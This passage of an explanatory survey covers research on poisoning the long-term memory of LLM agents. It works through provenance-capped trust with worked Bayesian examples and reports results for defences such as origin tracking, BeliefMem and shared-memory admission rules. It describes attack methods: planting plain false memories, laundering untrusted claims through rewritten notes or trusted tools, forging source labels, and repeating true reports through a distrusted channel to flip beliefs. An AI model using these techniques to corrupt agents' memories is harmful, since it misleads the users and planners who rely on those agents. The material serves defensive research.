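Stored poison did not always have an effect. Graphiti nearly always stored it but returned it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns extracted facts instead of the full record. Poisoning also had less effect when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. In that test, which mixed several kinds of task, the share of affected runs ranged from zero with Letta to 45 per cent with Memora.

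The poison spread to new entries in all five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement, which is another example of the problem of copied evidence.

### False statements that contain no instruction

A filter that looks for suspicious commands can miss a false statement about a port, because the statement may contain no commands. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false memories, about 1.2 per cent of the entries, to a set of long chat histories. The system's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Its filter, which caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in a separate test, rejected none of the false memories.

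A better filter of the same kind would probably not help much, because "Port B accepts refrigerated cargo" reads the same whether it is true or false. The software needs information from outside the text to check the claim.

### Confident wording and a cap on trust

Nous, the memory system that Singh tested on conflicting statements, can estimate a claim's reliability from its wording. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Hedged wording received 0.25. An attacker who controls the text can therefore make false claims appear reliable to the system, although Singh did not test the attack on a deployed product.

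Singh's remedy is to limit each claim's reliability by its provenance:

reliability = min(trust in the channel, reliability suggested by the wording)

A source's trust level caps the reliability of its claims. If a website has a trust level of 0.2, even its most confident claim gets a reliability of only 0.2, and hedged claims can get less.

Singh tested this in a simulation where four trusted reports had established a true value and an attacker then sent false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the system's belief, over 400 trials for each entry:

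| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of all reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time. Bayes' rule alone did not stop it, so the protection came from the cap.

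### Why the limit lies near one half

When a claim has two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds on the value it names by r/(1 − r). Even if the agent caps r at some value above 0.5, enough false reports will outweigh a fixed number of true ones.

Suppose two ports start out equally likely and four true reports, each with a reliability of 0.9, name port A. Together they make the odds on port A 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The number of false reports needed to make port B more likely depends on the cap:

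| Cap on the false reports | Factor for each report | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | No number is enough |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 22 |

This fits Singh's finding that the defence held against any number of reports at trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. Just above 0.5, an attack can succeed, but only with a very large number of reports.

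When a question has m possible answers, a report from a source with reliability 1/m gives no evidence for or against any of them. A reliability cap of 0.3 is therefore safe with two possible ports but not with four, where 53 false reports would outweigh the four true ones. A developer who sets one cap for every question could leave some questions unprotected.

### How true reports can damage a true belief

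The same formula has a side effect that Singh did not test. A report below the neutral point counts as evidence against the value it gives, so the 50 false reports in the simulation made the system more confident in the true value. But true reports through the same channel would make it less confident in that value.

Suppose the agent gives port A a probability of 0.9, and port A really is open. A website with a trust level of 0.2 then correctly reports that port A is open. With two possible ports, each report divides the odds by 4:

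| True reports from the website | Probability that port A is open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.12 |

An attacker who knew the formula could exploit this by repeating the truth through the distrusted channel. Seven true reports would be enough to reverse the belief that the four trusted reports had established. Hedged wording causes the same problem on a trusted channel. If "I think port A is open" gets a reliability of 0.25, it divides the odds on port A by 3, although the speaker meant it as weak support.

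The error comes from using one number for both trust and measured reliability. A trust level of 0.2 is a precaution, while a measured reliability of 0.2 means that checks found the source wrong 80 per cent of the time. Only the second is a reason to believe the opposite of what the source reports. A developer can fix this by keeping the reliability used in the formula at or above 1/m, unless verified outcomes show that the source does worse than chance. A distrusted report would then have no effect, so the 50 false reports would still fail and an attacker would gain nothing by repeating the truth.

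### What the cap costs

A cap on trust also blocks true corrections that arrive through a distrusted channel. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. Accuracy was 88 per cent where conflicts were rare and 21 per cent where there were many false reports. Singh attributes the loss to giving reliable information too little weight. With only two possible values, a trust level of 0.3 would also make the corrections count as evidence against the truth, which may explain some of the loss. A minimum trust level of 1/m, where m is the number of possible values, would prevent this, but the agent would still ignore the corrections.

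Karunanidhi found a similar drawback in a system that uses provenance to decide which memories to retrieve. The system ranks memories by adding a trust score to a score for similarity to the question. At the original setting, higher trust could make up for a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The false memories repeated the question's wording, which put them about 0.32 ahead on similarity, so the defence made almost no difference.

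Giving trust more weight raised accuracy on the poisoned memory from 30 to 47.5 per cent. But when there was no attack and the true evidence arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent. The system retrieved none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted channels, so that some untrusted text always gets through, but has not tested this.

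The shipping agent could combine the two ideas by retrieving a few untrusted reports and using them only to decide what to check. If an unfamiliar website reports that port A has closed, the agent can ask the port without first changing its belief.

Singh also assigned the trust levels by hand, so the experiments show what happens when those levels are right, but not how an agent could learn them. Verified outcomes can help an agent learn them, but a hostile website could earn a higher level by telling the truth until an important booking and then lying.

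### Tracking where a claim began

A cap fails if a false claim can move to a more trusted channel. In Singh's test, the attack succeeded every time when false content took on the high trust level of a tool it passed through, and failed every time when the content kept the trust level of its original channel. Singh did not build the software needed to trace content through real tools, and describes that task as harder than the Bayesian calculation.

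*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways a claim's untrusted origin can be hidden. The agent may rewrite the claim as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck's system records the channel a claim came through when the agent stores it, and anything derived from the claim inherits the lowest trust level among its sources. An untrusted claim can lead to a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that specific action.

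Louck compared this with other defences on eight language models. The table shows how often an attack led to a harmful action:

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack that hides the origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which entries came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed when stored | 0% | 0% |

Judging trust from content stopped direct attacks but gave no protection once the origin was hidden. Louck also proved that the origin-based rule is safe against these attacks in a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In the same model, no rule based on content or on a changeable record of derivation is safe. A further argument, only partly checked by computer, extends the proof of the origin-based rule's safety to larger memories.

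*MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographic record of origin to every entry and marks summaries of untrusted text as untrusted. Louck tested a rule modelled on this system. The rule allowed an action when it couldn't determine the origin. A stricter version that refused such actions stopped attacks through the agent's own notes, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

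Louck's guarantee depends on correctly identifying each channel, so a hacked tool that the agent trusts would still be dangerous. The guarantee also covers only consequential actions, so a false claim could still bias the agent's advice to a human planner, who might then make the wrong booking.

### Correcting false memories

These defences limit what false claims can do, but the agent also has to correct any that it already believes. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, present BeliefMem, which keeps several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with its own confidence score. For example, an agent whose booking requests time out can store both "port B is closed" and "the connection is unreliable". New support of strength d raises a conclusion's score p as follows:

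new p = min(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d), 0.99)

If p is 0.7 and d is 0.5, the new score is 0.85. Evidence for a competing conclusion cuts the score to 0.25.

The researchers selected 102 badly flawed memories from a household-task simulation, all cases where the correct conclusion was not among the retrieved memories. They made five accurate and five misleading observations available for each one and ran ten updates. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many memories as a system that stored only one conclusion, and took 4.75 updates on average.

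The rule that lets BeliefMem correct errors quickly also makes it easy to poison. Suppose many observations have raised the score of "port A is open" to 0.99. One false report that the port is closed cuts that score to 0.25 and adds "port A is closed" with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. The false conclusion then ranks first, however much evidence supported the true one. A later true report can reverse the ranking just as quickly. When reports conflict, BeliefMem's ranking therefore behaves much like "keep the newest value", although the older conclusion remains visible.

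The test does not show how BeliefMem would perform against an attacker who keeps sending false reports. BeliefMem also does not estimate each source's reliability, and it uses a language model to rate the strength of each observation. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and are not guaranteed to approach the truth.

### Deciding what enters a shared memory

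When several agents share a memory, a false claim from one can mislead all the others. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims to admit. Teams of six agents received invented information, some of it false, and wrote claims to a shared memory. Another model then answered questions using only that memory. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

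When the memory held one false claim and no true alternative, the answering model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. When a true claim was also present, it gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of cases, and both answers in another 29 per cent. This is a reason to keep conflicting claims instead of deleting all but one, though the benefit appeared in only one type of scenario. With three or more false claims alongside a true one, the model gave only the false answer in 42 per cent of cases.

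The most effective practical rule admitted new claims to memory from authoritative types of source if nothing contradicted them. It reduced false answers to 6 to 9 per cent, compared with 22 to 47 per cent for other rules that still let the model answer often. But this rule protects the memory only if an attacker can't forge the label that gives a source's type. When the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as an official document, the model repeated it in 70 per cent of scenarios.

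Rules that required independent support rejected word-for-word copies but accepted most reworded ones. They also admitted only 5 to 13 per cent of true claims, because many true claims had just one source. Tracking origins can show that two reports are independent but not that either is true, so even a rule given a perfect record of which sources had copied others admitted 95 per cent of false claims that came from a second, independent source.

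Checking whether a claim agrees with other records doesn't solve this problem. A-MemGuard, which compares a claim with its cited sources and similar memories, rejected almost no false claims with three of the four models and 18 per cent of them with the fourth. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against a few planted records but fails when forgeries that agree with each other outnumber the genuine records.

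### What must come from outside the estimate

A Bayesian estimate can lower an agent's trust in a source that turns hostile. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps such an estimate for each agent that writes to a shared memory. In one test, an agent behaved well and then added contradictory content, and its trust score fell by 72 per cent. However, the estimate can't show who wrote an entry or whether a recorded result is genuine.

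| Problem | What the estimate can do | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A source begins to lie | Reduce the weight of all its claims | Checks that the source doesn't control |
| One claim appears many times | Weigh each independent report | A record of which reports share an origin |
| A false claim sounds confident | Apply a limit on trust | A limit based on a channel the attacker can't forge |
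| Somebody plants an entry in the log | Lower trust in the log after errors | The entry's original source, recorded when the agent stores it |
| Somebody invents a successful result | Nothing, because it counts as a success | Result records that ordinary memory writing can't change |

The shipping agent should therefore keep its verified outcomes separate from its notes, and only the software that receives replies from ports should be able to change those outcomes. The agent should record a website as the source of any note copied from it, even if the agent has reworded the note.

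Recording the origin also lets the agent repair its estimates after an attack. Suppose the log started at Beta(1, 1) and was right in 12 checks and wrong in six, for a mean of 0.65. If the agent later traces five of those errors to one website, it can move them to the website's record. The log's estimate then becomes Beta(13, 2), with a mean of 0.87, while the website's estimate falls. The software can also find all other entries derived from that website and stop using them until the agent has checked them.
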